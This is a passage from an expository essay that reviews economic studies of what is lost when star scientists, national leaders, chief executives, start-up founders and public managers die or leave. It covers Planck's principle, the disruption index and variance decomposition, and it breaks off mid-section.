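The evidence about close coauthors is fairly strong because it agrees with the pattern in *Superstar Extinction*. But when Si and Wang tried three other measures of distance, the extra loss among close coauthors mostly disappeared. They attribute this to those measures sorting people into the wrong groups.

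The loss among distant coauthors is less certain. The fall in their number of papers appeared under all three other measures, but Si and Wang found no clear loss ten years after the death when they followed the distant group by itself. A formal test also could not rule out that losses simply shrink with distance. The study had no comparison group whose star had lived, so its evidence on how much anyone loses is weaker than its evidence on who loses more.

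Coauthors may also depend on a star to reach other people. *Stars and Brokers*, a study of medical scientists, found that coauthors lost more after a star's death if they had relied more on the star for access to researchers they could not otherwise reach. Azoulay and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind, but they measured how central the star was in the whole network of elite scientists. A central star may still introduce nobody new to a coauthor who is already well connected.

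### Colleagues and students

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied how the dismissals affected the researchers who stayed. Jaravel and colleagues report his finding that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's output by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. But according to Oettl, Waldinger found no sign that researchers suffered from losing other colleagues in their department, even those in the same specialty.

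Together with the result for inventors' coworkers, this suggests that people lose much more when they have worked with the person who is gone. A death on the same campus can also have opposite effects that cancel out, because the survivors may lose the star's advice but take over some of the star's laboratory space, students and internal grants. Si and Wang found some evidence of this among coauthors at the star's own institution. Those in distant specialties had especially large losses, but those in close specialties, who had probably competed with the star for the same resources, had no clear loss.

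The arrival of a star has similarly mixed effects. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found in *Why Stars Matter* that when a university department hires a star, the output of its existing members does not rise overall. It rises for those in related subjects but falls for those in unrelated ones. The main benefit is that the department recruits better people afterward.

This may explain why a department can suffer badly even if its remaining members publish as much as before. In later work, Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss lasted for decades, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. The drop in a department's output includes the papers that the dismissed scientists would have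 written there and those of the strong researchers they would have attracted, which studies of surviving colleagues don't count.

Students suffered much more than faculty colleagues. In a 2010 paper on doctoral students in mathematics, Waldinger estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points.

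An established professor has a research topic, grants and coauthors elsewhere, so one colleague in the same department may contribute little. But a doctoral student depends on a few local people to suggest a problem, teach the methods and notice mistakes, and has only a few years to learn from them.

*Superstar Extinction* reports that after a star scientist died, output fell most among coauthors who were early in their careers. The decline was no longer statistically clear for those more than 25 years past their degree. Coauthors who had worked with no other elite scientist lost 15 percent of their output, while those who were members of the National Academy or had comparable honors lost almost none.

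Former trainees who had become professors did not lose more than other coauthors when their supervisor died. They had already learned what the supervisor had to teach, unlike a second-year student whose supervisor dies.

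## What a research field loses and gains when a star scientist dies

Excluding the star's own papers, former coauthors write only about one in nine papers in a star's field. People who never worked with the star write the rest, and the star's death may affect them very differently.

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins less because it persuades its opponents than because they "eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already knowing it. The economist Paul Samuelson shortened this to the quip that science progresses funeral by funeral. Sociologists call the idea *Planck's principle*.

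Studies of who accepts a new theory first have usually found that age makes little difference. David Hull and colleagues found that it was only a minor factor in the acceptance of evolution after Darwin. Peter Messeri found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that studies of scientific revolutions are unlikely to find much resistance, because ignoring a theory that has clearly succeeded puts a scientist at a great disadvantage. They thought established scientists might have more influence over everyday research, where several approaches compete and no single result decides between them. Their 2019 paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, measures what happens to such research after a star dies.

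### How the study defined a field

The economists started with 12,935 elite American life scientists, of whom 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. About 41 percent died suddenly and 51 percent after a long illness. A scientist who knows she is dying can arrange for someone to take over her work, but the main results hold for both kinds of death.

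To identify each star's subfields, the economists took every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, as head of the laboratory. For each one, they used a tool in PubMed, the National Library of Medicine's database, to list the papers most similar in subject keywords, title and abstract. Each list counts as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a San Francisco biologist who died in 2003, was the last author of 12 papers in his final five years, so he had 12 subfields. One consists of the 72 papers most similar to his 1998 article on how yeast forms spores.

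The 452 stars worked in a total of 3,076 subfields, most of them small. By the year its star died, the average subfield had accumulated 76 papers.

If the economists had instead defined a field by citations, for example as all the papers that cite the star, they would have left out anyone who worked on the star's questions without using the star's work. Such people turned out to be an important part of the result.

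For comparison, the economists looked for similar papers by stars who were still alive. A match had to come from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, and its star had to be within five years of the dead star's age. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The economists built a subfield around each matching paper in the same way, which gave them 31,142 subfields whose star had lived. The two groups of subfields had almost the same number of papers and similar trends before the deaths.

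### Fewer papers from collaborators, more from everyone else

The table gives the difference-in-differences estimates, leaving out the stars' own papers.

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the death | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% | −29% to −11% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% | +3% to +15% |
| All | +5.2% | −1% to +11% |

The rise is smaller than the fall in percentage terms, but it applies to many more papers. Collaborators wrote about 11 percent of the papers and other people wrote 89 percent, so the overall change should be about

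0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% = −2.3% + 7.7% = +5.4%

In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, the star's collaborators write about two fewer after the star dies, and other people write about eight more. The net increase of about six papers is close to the direct estimate of 5.2 percent. The total is imprecise, though, and the data are also consistent with no change.

The 20.7 percent fall is much larger than the 5 to 8 percent fall in coauthors' total output in *Superstar Extinction*. The two studies cover different groups of stars, but the gap suggests that many coauthors moved to other subjects after the star's death instead of giving up research. Grants followed a similar pattern to papers. The number of NIH grants supporting collaborators' work in the subfield fell by about 23 percent, while the number supporting other people's work rose by about 12 percent. The changes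 in publications kept growing over time.

However, the subfields did not necessarily get bigger. On average, both groups of subfields published most about two years before the death and then shrank. Those that had lost a star shrank more slowly.

The extra papers are also few. Outsiders published about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so an 8.6 percent increase amounts to one extra paper every three or four years. The average star worked in about seven subfields, which makes roughly two extra papers a year per death.

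Whether a field publishes more papers overall after a star's death depends on how much the star had been writing. If other scientists would have produced 100 papers in some period, the death raises their output to about 105. The field ends up with fewer papers in total if the star would have written more than about five in that period.

### What the newcomers wrote

The extra papers were disproportionately likely to become important, at least by citations. The economists ranked each paper against all the biomedical papers published in the same year and measured the change separately for each level:

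| Citation rank of papers by non-collaborators | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3%, within the range of chance |
| Second quarter | +1%, within the range of chance |
| Third quarter | +3%, within the range of chance |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

Most of the growth in newcomers' papers was in work close to the star's own. These papers rose by about 10 percent, while papers on more distant topics did not clearly change.

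The newcomers approached these central questions with ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14 percent, while the number that cited at least some of its work did not rise. Papers that did not cite the star increased by 16 percent, twice as much as those that did. The growth also came from papers that cited recent work rather than older work.

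Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They were mostly experienced researchers from other fields, not the young generation Planck described, who grew up with the new idea. Only about 1 percent of the papers in the subfields came from people publishing for the first time.

When a star scientist dies, several people who never trained under her or worked with her often take her place. They study similar problems but use different methods and sources, so they are probably not continuing her program. The field could therefore lose a promising line of research that depended on her approach, even while its output rises.

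### Why they had stayed away

Few of the 452 stars held positions that would have let them reject outsiders' grants or papers. Only three had served on an NIH review panel in the five years before their death, and only three had edited a journal. Leaving these people out hardly changes the results.

The economists conclude that a star's reputation is often enough to discourage outsiders. After the death of a star with more citations than the median, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent. For less cited stars, the rise was about 4 percent, which could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the economists compared stars by funding. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 18 percent after the death of a well-funded star and by 1 percent after the death of a less well-funded one.

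In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), the physicist Aaron Clauset describes how a star could hold back new ideas without trying to. Many people in a field have built their own work on the star's ideas because they found them useful. They pay attention to the star and may be slow to accept anything that doesn't fit. The philosopher Kevin Zollman adds that scientists usually have more ideas than time, so if getting one into a tight-knit field takes a lot of work, it makes sense to pursue another.

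Outsiders may also avoid a subject because the star is good at it and will probably solve the interesting problems first. When the star dies, those problems become available. This would also draw the most newcomers into the fields of the most accomplished stars, even if nobody had kept out a better idea. Publication records can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show why a scientist decided against entering a field.

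Some fields stayed hard to enter after the star was gone. Among the subfields of the most cited stars, the economists compared those where a possible barrier was weak with those where it was strong:

| Possible barrier | Rise in outsiders' papers where it was weak | Where it was strong |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the subfield closely resemble each other | 22% | 7% |
| Papers in the subfield often cite each other | 17% | 10% |
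| Authors mostly write with the same circle of people | 14% | 7% |
| The star's collaborators write many journal editorials, a sign that they are editors | 16% | 9% |
| The star's collaborators sit on NIH panels | 14% | −8%, within the range of chance |
| The star's collaborators hold much of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

In every row, outsiders' papers rose more where the barrier was weaker. The star's friends can therefore plausibly protect a field from newcomers, even though the star rarely did so directly. But the economists call the evidence on the first three barriers tentative, because none of those differences is statistically significant. Although deaths are more or less random, whether a field is tight-knit is not, so tight-knit fields may differ from others in ways unrelated to how they treat outsiders. For example, a field with very similar papers may have fewer unanswered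 questions.

### Whether stars hold science back

Azoulay and colleagues reject the conclusion that science would progress faster without its stars. In a 2018 version of the paper, they wrote that they were "not arguing that stars are a net negative", which they considered quite unlikely given what these people had achieved. In *Deaths of prominent life scientists tend to be followed by a surge* (2019), Dizikes reported Azoulay's view that stars are not bad but "maybe they tend to overstay their welcome".

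A field can gain from a star's death even if it would not have existed without her. The newcomers who enter after she dies are unusually likely to become stars themselves, so they may one day discourage others from entering.

Even the gain after a star's death may not benefit science as a whole. The newcomers wrote more in the dead star's subfields and less elsewhere, without publishing more papers in total or winning more grants. Suppose a chemist publishes ten papers in five years either way, but after a star's death writes two of them on the star's subject. The star's subfield gains two papers that other subfields lose. Science benefits only if those two are more valuable than the ones she would have written otherwise, which nobody can observe.

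The high citation counts are some evidence that the move was worthwhile, but citations measure attention, which a paper can attract without being right or useful. Newcomers might also bring readers with them. If the chemist's old colleagues follow her work, her paper on the star's subject may collect citations from two fields, while an equally good paper by an insider collects them from one. So the results are stronger evidence that the star affected the direction of research than that the new direction was an improvement.

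The study has mixed evidence on whether stars stay too long. The largest increases came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before the death, as we would expect if some stars continue to dominate a field after their best work is done. But most of the overall effect came from stars who died relatively young. For those who died at an advanced age, the estimated effect was small and imprecise. If stars simply stayed too long, the deaths of the oldest should have had the largest effect. Perhaps the oldest stars had already lost much of their influence, so outsiders no longer had to wait for them to die.

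A star's control of a field may also have benefits. A new subject can progress faster if everyone shares the same methods and assumptions, and the chance to lead a field may encourage scientists to take risks early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues therefore drew no firm policy conclusions from the paper, but Azoulay suggested in an interview with Inside Higher Ed that funders and journals should create more ways for new people to enter a field. This seems reasonable, since it could bring in outsiders while the star is still there to help collaborators.

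### Aging scientists and older ideas

The 2019 study does not seem to have been directly replicated with other deaths or in another science, and it warns against applying its findings to fields organized very differently. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reuses the 2019 study's subfields but includes the deaths only to separate their effect from the effects it investigates. *Don't follow the leader* (2023), a study of physics, concludes that superstars inhibit innovation, though it also considers them well placed to help early-career researchers work across disciplines. Physicists who choose to follow a star may differ from those who don't, a problem that studying deaths helps to avoid.

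The largest recent test of Planck's idea, published by Haochuan Cui and colleagues in *Science* in May 2026, examined scientists as they age instead of when they die. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that the study followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. Older scientists more often combined existing ideas in new ways but less often wrote "disruptive" papers, which displace earlier work. The references in a scientist's papers got about a month older with each year of their career.

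According to Pittwire (2026), the work a scientist cites most was typically published two years before the scientist's first paper. Cui and colleagues also compared early drafts with the published versions and found that older reviewers push authors to cite older work. If so, senior scientists may affect a field's direction through routine reviews, even if few of them edit journals or sit on grant panels.

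Much of this depends on the *disruption index*, which sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite only the paper in question, those that cite both it and its references, and those that cite only its references. The index is

D = (number citing only the paper − number citing both) ÷ total number in all three groups

A score of 1 means that later papers cite the paper but none of the work it was based on, which is taken as a sign that it has replaced that work.

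*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) argues that the index measures only a change in what people cite. A paper can have a positive score even if hardly anyone reads it. If two later papers cite only that paper and one cites both it and its references, the score is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. In Cui and colleagues' own data, Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5 and 56 percent. China had 26.9 percent, although its scientists had been publishing for about as long on average. It is more likely that scientists in small or poorly funded research systems cite different literature than that Iraqi scientists were overturning established ideas twice as often as Chinese ones.

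They also question a comparison of American and British science from which Cui and colleagues concluded that ending mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994 made American scientists cite older work. But the difference was statistically clear only in 1998 and 1999, and was about 0.3 years. The average age of references has also been rising for a century, so an aging workforce is not needed to explain why scientists now cite older papers.

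*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) suggests that the disruption index may mostly capture something other than the ability to produce foundational work. But several of the paper's alternative measures also fell with career age, so the decline may not be entirely a product of the index.

This criticism affects the 2019 study less, because its main results use counts of papers, not the disruption index. But Azoulay and colleagues used a version of the index to argue that the newcomers' papers had not radically disrupted the star's field. They described many small changes of direction, in which new ideas gain ground without necessarily replacing the old ones. If the index is unreliable, the newcomers may have been more or less revolutionary than they concluded.

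Scientists may also be able to renew their own work without anyone dying. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, studied 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. They measured how quickly each person moved into new fields, using the formula

number of fields ∝ (number of papers)^β

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so each time his number of papers grew tenfold, his number of fields grew about fivefold. A physicist chosen as a typical specialist had a β of 0.23, so his grew by only about 70 percent. The quarter of scientists with the highest β were more likely than specialists to write disruptive papers at every stage of their careers. Late in their careers, they wrote them about as often as specialists just starting out.

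Their disruption scores still declined with age, and the study relies on the same disputed index. People who change fields may also have already been more original. But the result is consistent with the 2019 study, in which the highly cited work after a star's death came mostly from experienced scientists who were new to the subject. Scientists may benefit from being newcomers at any age, and a star who changes fields could leave room for newcomers in her old field while she is still alive to advise them.

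## Measured effects of the people in charge

A star scientist usually runs a laboratory, not a program with thousands of staff and a budget from Congress. Economists have mostly measured what leaders contribute by studying countries, companies and government offices, which are numerous and keep comparable records. Their leaders also sometimes die, fall ill or move to another post.

### National leaders

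Jones and Olken could analyze 57 of the 77 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

They could not simply average these changes. If good and bad leaders are equally likely to die, growth falls after some deaths and rises after others. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 percent afterward. In Mozambique, it went from −7.7 percent under Samora Machel to 2.4 percent. Over all 57 deaths, the average change was almost exactly zero. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction:

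J = (change in growth)² ÷ (squared change expected by chance), averaged over the deaths

If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. It was 1.31. The effect of having a leader one standard deviation better than average is then

√((J − 1) × variance of annual growth ÷ 5) = √(0.31 × 36 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year

The 36 is the square of 6 percentage points, the standard deviation of annual growth in these countries. The 5 is the number of years on each side of the death. After a decade, an extra 1.5 points a year makes a country about 16 percent richer. The formula assumes that leaders and their successors are no more alike than two leaders picked at random. If they are more alike, as seems likely, leaders matter more than this estimate implies.

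The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies, which they attribute to other institutions limiting what a democratic leader can do. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest for those who ruled without political parties or a legislature. It also remained when Jones and Olken ignored the first two years after each death, so temporary turmoil alone does not explain it.

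Democracies may also show no effect because, when a prime minister dies, the successor often comes from the same party and has similar policies. A prime minister could therefore have great power but a small individual effect, because the successor would have used that power in much the same way. Jones and Olken point out that their test can't detect leaders' influence if successive leaders are too similar.

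National economic growth varies so much that chance alone gives the difference between two five-year averages a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points, more than twice the effect of a good leader. This is why *Leader Value Added* found that few national leaders had made a statistically significant contribution to growth. Chance variation also makes a single death, such as Korolev's, weak evidence about leaders in general.

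### Chief executives in the hospital

Deaths of chief executives are too rare for some studies. In one sample of Danish companies, a chief executive died in only 0.2 percent of company-years but spent at least a day in the hospital in 6.5 percent. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses hospital stays to measure how companies do when their chief executive is temporarily away, with data on 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012.

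A ten-day hospital stay by the head of a company lowered its operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 percent of the average. That is a large effect for ten days, but people who go to the hospital usually miss much more work than the days they spend there. Danish employees who spent four to six days in the hospital were absent for 39 days that year on average, compared with seven days for those who were never admitted.

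To check whether poor results cause illness rather than the reverse, the economists looked only at conditions that medical research does not link to stress, and found similar effects. They also found that a company's current performance did not predict whether its chief executive would later go to the hospital. Executives might also hurry back to work when business is good, so the economists used how often each condition leads to a long stay across Denmark, which does not depend on how one executive's company is doing.

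The effect was larger at family firms, at firms with no board and at fast-growing firms. It was about half as large when the patient was another senior manager. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from losing any senior person for several weeks, and only part of it is specific to the top job.

However, these results mainly measure the effect of temporarily doing without a chief executive. Bennedsen and colleagues found that companies were more likely to replace a chief executive who had been in hospital, but profitability also fell at companies that kept the same one. The results do not show how a company would do under a different chief executive, because it could suffer badly during a month without its boss and still do just as well under somebody else.

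In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), Bennedsen and colleagues found that company performance declined after chief executives or their immediate family members died, but not after board members died. Some companies, however, gain when a chief executive dies and a replacement takes over. In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2024), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth studied how share prices reacted to chief executives' deaths and concluded that many chief executives reduce the value of their companies. Share prices tended to rise when old chief executives died. Investors seem to have judged the executives fairly well, since the price changes predicted changes in the companies' operating performance.

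### Start-ups that lose a founder

A founder's death does much more damage to a small young company. Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, studied Norwegian companies founded between 1999 and 2007 by someone who owned more than half the shares. The typical company had three employees in its first year. By the end of 2010, 205 of the founders had died. The economists matched each of their companies with a similar one that started in the same year and whose founder was still alive, and compared the two groups using difference-in-differences:

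| Outcome | Estimated effect of the founder's death |
|---|---|
| Company still active | −16 percentage points |
| Sales | −51% |
| Assets | −59% |
| Return on assets | No clear change |

The companies that lost a founder did not recover, although Becker and Hvide had expected the decline to be temporary. The gap in survival between them and the other companies was 14 percentage points in the first two years after the death and 15 points in the three years after that. Some heirs may have closed a business they did not want, but that can't fully explain the gap, because 20 percent of the companies that lost a founder went bankrupt, compared with 10 percent of the others.

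The survival figure is more reliable than the percentages for sales and assets. The economists counted a closed company's sales as zero. Zero has no logarithm, so they added 10 to every company's sales before taking logarithms. Suppose every company sells 1,000 a year, measured in thousands of kroner, and that founders' deaths close an extra 16 percent of companies but have no other effect. Total sales then fall by 16 percent, but this method gives

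0.16 × ln(10 ÷ 1,010) ≈ −0.74, which converts to a fall of 52 percent

If we measure the same sales in single kroner, the fall is 84 percent, so the 51 percent in the table doesn't mean that half the sales disappeared.

Becker and Hvide later expanded the study to nearly 1,500 deaths in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022). According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the larger study covers 73,000 companies and counts anyone who owned at least 10 percent at the start as a founder. A founder's death mainly affected survival at small start-ups and growth at larger ones, where sales fell by about 60 percent on average. The extra data changed an important conclusion, because the earlier version had found no clear effect among the largest fifth of companies.

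The 60 percent figure is also uncertain, because the later study used a different transformation with a similar weakness. A better measure is a start-up's chance of being in the top 10 percent by sales or employment. A founder's death lowered that chance by about 2.5 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average start-up's 10 percent chance.

These companies lost a founder and a manager at the same time, and any sudden change of manager can be disruptive. To separate the two effects, the 2015 version compared the deaths of 142 chief executives who had founded their companies with the deaths of 114 who had not. Companies were much more likely to close after losing a founder, though the difference was significant only at the 7 percent level. Most of the harm came from the deaths of founders who worked at the company, rather than those who only owned it.

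Founders may be hard to replace partly because lenders trust them personally. Medeiros (2021) used records from Brazil's central bank and found that a start-up's probability of default rose by 7 percentage points after a founder died. Another version of the paper reports that credit to the start-up fell by 63 percent. Both effects came mainly from the deaths of founders who were also managers.

### The rest of the founding team

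The first people a founder hires may also be hard to replace. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) used American census and tax records to match each of about 25,000 start-ups that had lost a member of their original team to an early death with a similar start-up that had not.

The records do not name the founders of most companies, so the economists inferred who they were from pay. At corporations, they counted people as founders if they were there from the first quarter and were among the three best-paid people in the first year. At businesses with a single owner, they counted the owner and the two best-paid employees. They called everyone else who worked there in the first year an *early joiner*.

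The table shows the average effect over the five years after a death in the first six years of a company's life:

| Person who died | Employment | Revenue | Employment at companies that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | −25% | −29% | −7% |
| Early joiner | −6% | −6% | −3.5% |

Most of the harm from a founder's death comes from companies that close soon afterward. Start-ups that lost a founder were 26 percent more likely to close within a year, and this figure was about the same five years later. Companies that survived the first year therefore had no extra risk of closing after that, and their employment was only 7 percent lower. These survivors may have been unusually resilient, in which case the 7 percent understates the effect. But Choi and colleagues found that, before the founder's death, these companies had grown at about the same rate as the surviving companies in the comparison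 group.

Losing an early joiner rarely closed a company, but the damage lasted at least ten years. Companies that lost someone hired in their second year recovered within a few years. The economists explain that a company's first employees work out its routines and build its relationships with customers, and that much of this knowledge is never written down. In support of this, losing an early joiner did about twice as much damage in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where relationships with particular customers matter more. The damage was also greater in teams of five or fewer.

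Becker and Hvide found no clear effect when a company lost an employee who owned a minority of the shares. The Norwegian sample was probably too small to detect an effect of 6 percent, so this finding does not contradict the American result.

Founders mattered about as much to older companies as to younger ones, at least in the first twelve years. Losing a founder reduced employment by 25 percent at companies up to five years old and by 24 percent at companies between six and eleven. Losing an early joiner reduced it by 6 percent in the younger group and 10 percent in the older one. One reason for the increase may be that less valuable employees tend to leave, so the early joiners who remain after several years are the ones the company most needs.

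### Founders whom investors replace

Venture capital investors often replace a start-up's founder with an outside executive, even though these results might suggest keeping founders for as long as possible. Start-ups that replace their founders tend to perform worse than others, but that could be because investors step in when a company is already in trouble.

In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) estimated the effect of replacing a start-up's founder by using changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict people from leaving to work for a competitor. The changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire, for reasons unrelated to how any one start-up was doing. They found that the replacements that resulted from these changes improved performance.

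This finding is compatible with the studies of deaths. A founder can die when nobody is ready to take over, whereas investors can wait until they find someone they think will do better. A founder who is replaced can also explain the job to the successor. Companies with venture capital also differ from most of the start-ups in the Norwegian and American data in that they usually need to grow fast, which may require skills the founder lacks.

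### Managers in public agencies

Because government offices often rotate their managers, they are useful for studying the effects of replacing one. Fenizia followed 851 managers at 494 offices of Italy's social security agency from 2011 to 2017. The offices all process benefit claims, so Fenizia could measure productivity as the number of claims handled per worker, adjusted for the claims' complexity. If productivity tends to rise wherever a manager goes and fall when they leave, the manager is probably the reason.

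Fenizia (2022) found in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* that a manager one standard deviation better than average raised an office's productivity by 10 percent. These managers could not easily fire people or pay them more. Most of the gain came because older employees chose to retire and the office did its work with fewer people. Assigning the same managers to different offices could have raised the agency's total output by at least 6.9 percent.

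Such studies assume that managers' moves are unrelated to other changes in the offices. *Managers and Productivity in Retail*, which uses the same approach for store managers, warns that how companies choose which managers to move can bias the results. If an agency sends its best managers to offices that have just had a bad year, regression to the mean will make those managers look even better.

Individuals also seem to matter in government purchasing. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) compared the prices Russian public bodies paid for nearly identical items, using data on 16 million purchases. They attributed 39 percent of the variation to the officials and organizations that managed the purchases, so the share due to individual officials alone is smaller. The estimate also depends on the method, since Best and colleagues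 had put it at 60 percent in 2018.

Changing how an organization selects its managers can have a large effect. Chile introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for the heads of its public hospitals. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle (2025) found that this reduced hospital deaths by 8 percent, and that a change in the mix of patients did not explain the fall. Many of the new heads had studied management and replaced doctors who had not. The improvement came from hospitals that hired better-qualified heads, which suggests that who ran a hospital mattered and that the old system had often chosen badly.

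### How much of a company's performance is due to its chief executive

Management researchers often express the importance of chief executives as a share of the variation in company profits. Their method, *variance decomposition*, divides that variation among the year, the industry, the company, the chief executive, and an unexplained remainder. If profits at one company are consistently higher under one chief executive than under the next, the method attributes the difference to the chief executives.

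In 2014 Markus Fitza argued that much of this apparent effect is chance. Imagine that profits are completely random from year to year and that chief executives have no influence on them. Each company has three chief executives over 15 years, who serve five years each. By luck, one of them will have better years than the others, and the method will credit that person for it. With data on many such companies, the share of the variation that the method attributes to chief executives is about

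(chief executives per company − 1) ÷ years per company = 2 ÷ 15 ≈ 13 percent

The true share is zero. Fitza concluded that most of the effect in published studies could have arisen in this way.

Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that Fitza had overstated the role of chance. They preferred *multilevel models*, which estimate how much chief executives' averages would differ by luck and subtract it:

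true variance between chief executives = observed variance between their averages − (yearly variance due to chance ÷ years in office)

If the observed variance is 30, the yearly variance due to chance is 100 and each chief executive serves five years, chance accounts for 100 ÷ 5 = 20 of the observed variance, leaving a true variance of 10. Quigley and Graffin found that the effect of chief executives was still well above what chance would produce. Fitza replied that the effect was mostly due to chance.

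Fitza was right that the simple method finds an effect even where none exists, and multilevel models are a reasonable correction for luck that changes from year to year. But some luck lasts longer. If the oil price is high for most of one chief executive's tenure and low for most of the next, an oil company's profits will differ between the two, and the model may attribute part of the difference to the executives.

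A company may also choose a chief executive because of a decision it has already made. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), an earlier version of the Danish hospital study, gives the example of a company that wants to borrow more and hires someone with experience of managing debt. The company's debt then rises, but the board might have found a way to borrow more without that person. Neither method can fully separate what chief executives do from why boards appoint them. Studies of deaths and illness are less affected by this problem.

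The two sides also disagree less about the value of a good chief executive than about the share of the variance in profits that chief executives account for. If that share is 5 percent, a chief executive who is a standard deviation better than average raises profits by √0.05 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations. If it is 20 percent, four times as large, the increase is √0.20 ≈ 0.45 standard deviations, only twice as large.

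### Heads of research programs

There is much less evidence about the people who run research programs. Fenizia could compare hundreds of managers who did the same job, with claims processed as a common measure of output. That kind of comparison is harder at ARPA-E, the American agency that funds early-stage energy technology, although it seems a promising place to look because it hires program directors for limited terms and lets them decide much of what to fund and when to stop. ARPA-E has far fewer directors, and they work on different technologies. If a battery program succeeds and a biofuel program fails, the reason may be that the battery problem was easier.

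Large defense and space projects change managers fairly often, but usually for reasons related to how the project is going, as with Robinson and the Webb telescope. Simply comparing a project's performance before and after the change would therefore be misleading.

No study has measured the effect of replacing the head of a large research program at random, and it would be very hard to do. Suppose good heads finish their programs 10 percent sooner than ordinary ones, and that the time programs take varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 40 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an experiment would need

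2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (40 ÷ 10)² ≈ 250 programs

with good heads, and as many again with ordinary ones. No government has ever run 500 programs on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

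## Why the case histories and the statistical studies point different ways

Without such an experiment, a funder deciding how much to stake on one person has to rely on the case histories and the studies of scientists' deaths. The histories seem to show that a research program depends almost entirely on that person, while the studies seem to show that it hardly depends on them at all. Both conclusions rest on premises that the evidence doesn't support.

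### The argument for backing the person

The argument from the histories goes like this:

1. The greatest research programs had forceful, unusual leaders, such as Groves and Rickover.
2. Those programs would have failed, or finished far too late, under anyone else.
3. A funder can recognize such people in advance.
4. So a funder should choose the person first and the project second.

The first premise is true, but forceful leaders also ran programs that failed. Korolev could also overpower his opponents, but the Moon rocket he began failed on all four of its launches.

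The second premise is doubtful in the cases where we know something about the leader's replacement. Another capable engineer would probably have delivered the atomic bomb one to five months later than Groves did, and without Rickover the first nuclear submarine might have arrived a year or two later. Such delays can matter a great deal, but they are much smaller than the premise requires.

The third premise is the weakest. Even Bush, who had wanted a stronger officer, misjudged Groves when they first met. Mukunda gives a reason to expect such mistakes. In *The Tragedy—and Potential Triumph—of Leadership*, a chapter of his book *Indispensable*, he warns that the best and worst leaders can seem very similar, and that essentially the same processes produce both. If so, a funder looking for another Rickover will also find people who share his manners but lack his judgment.

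### The argument that individuals hardly matter

The argument from the death studies reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. When a star scientist dies unexpectedly, the output of former coauthors falls by only 5 to 8 percent.
2. That fall measures how much the star mattered.
3. Other important people are no harder to replace than these stars.
4. So individuals hardly matter.

The first premise has good support. The second is wrong because the loss of 5 to 8 percent applies to each coauthor. The average star had 47 coauthors, so the total loss equals the work of about 2.4 to 3.8 of them. A few stars with very many coauthors raise the average. The median star had 37, so the total loss equals the work of about 1.9 to 3 coauthors.

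The star's own work must be added to this. The 8 percent already includes papers that the star and coauthor would have written together, so 2.4 is the safer starting point. The average star had published 140 papers and the average coauthor 88, in a career about eight years shorter, so the star's own output adds perhaps 1.5, for a total of about 4. On this rough count, other people would have done more than half of the lost work.

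The typical coauthor was also well placed to cope. Azoulay and colleagues found that coauthors had worked with about three other elite scientists on average, and more than a quarter were in the elite group themselves. Coauthors who had worked with no other elite scientist lost more.

Newcomers offset some of the loss. In the 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues, the newcomers' extra papers made up for the collaborators' missing ones within five years, though this meant less work on other subjects.

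### A few percent and a few months

The death studies count papers, while the histories ask when a program finished. A simple formula converts one into the other, if the work slows evenly:

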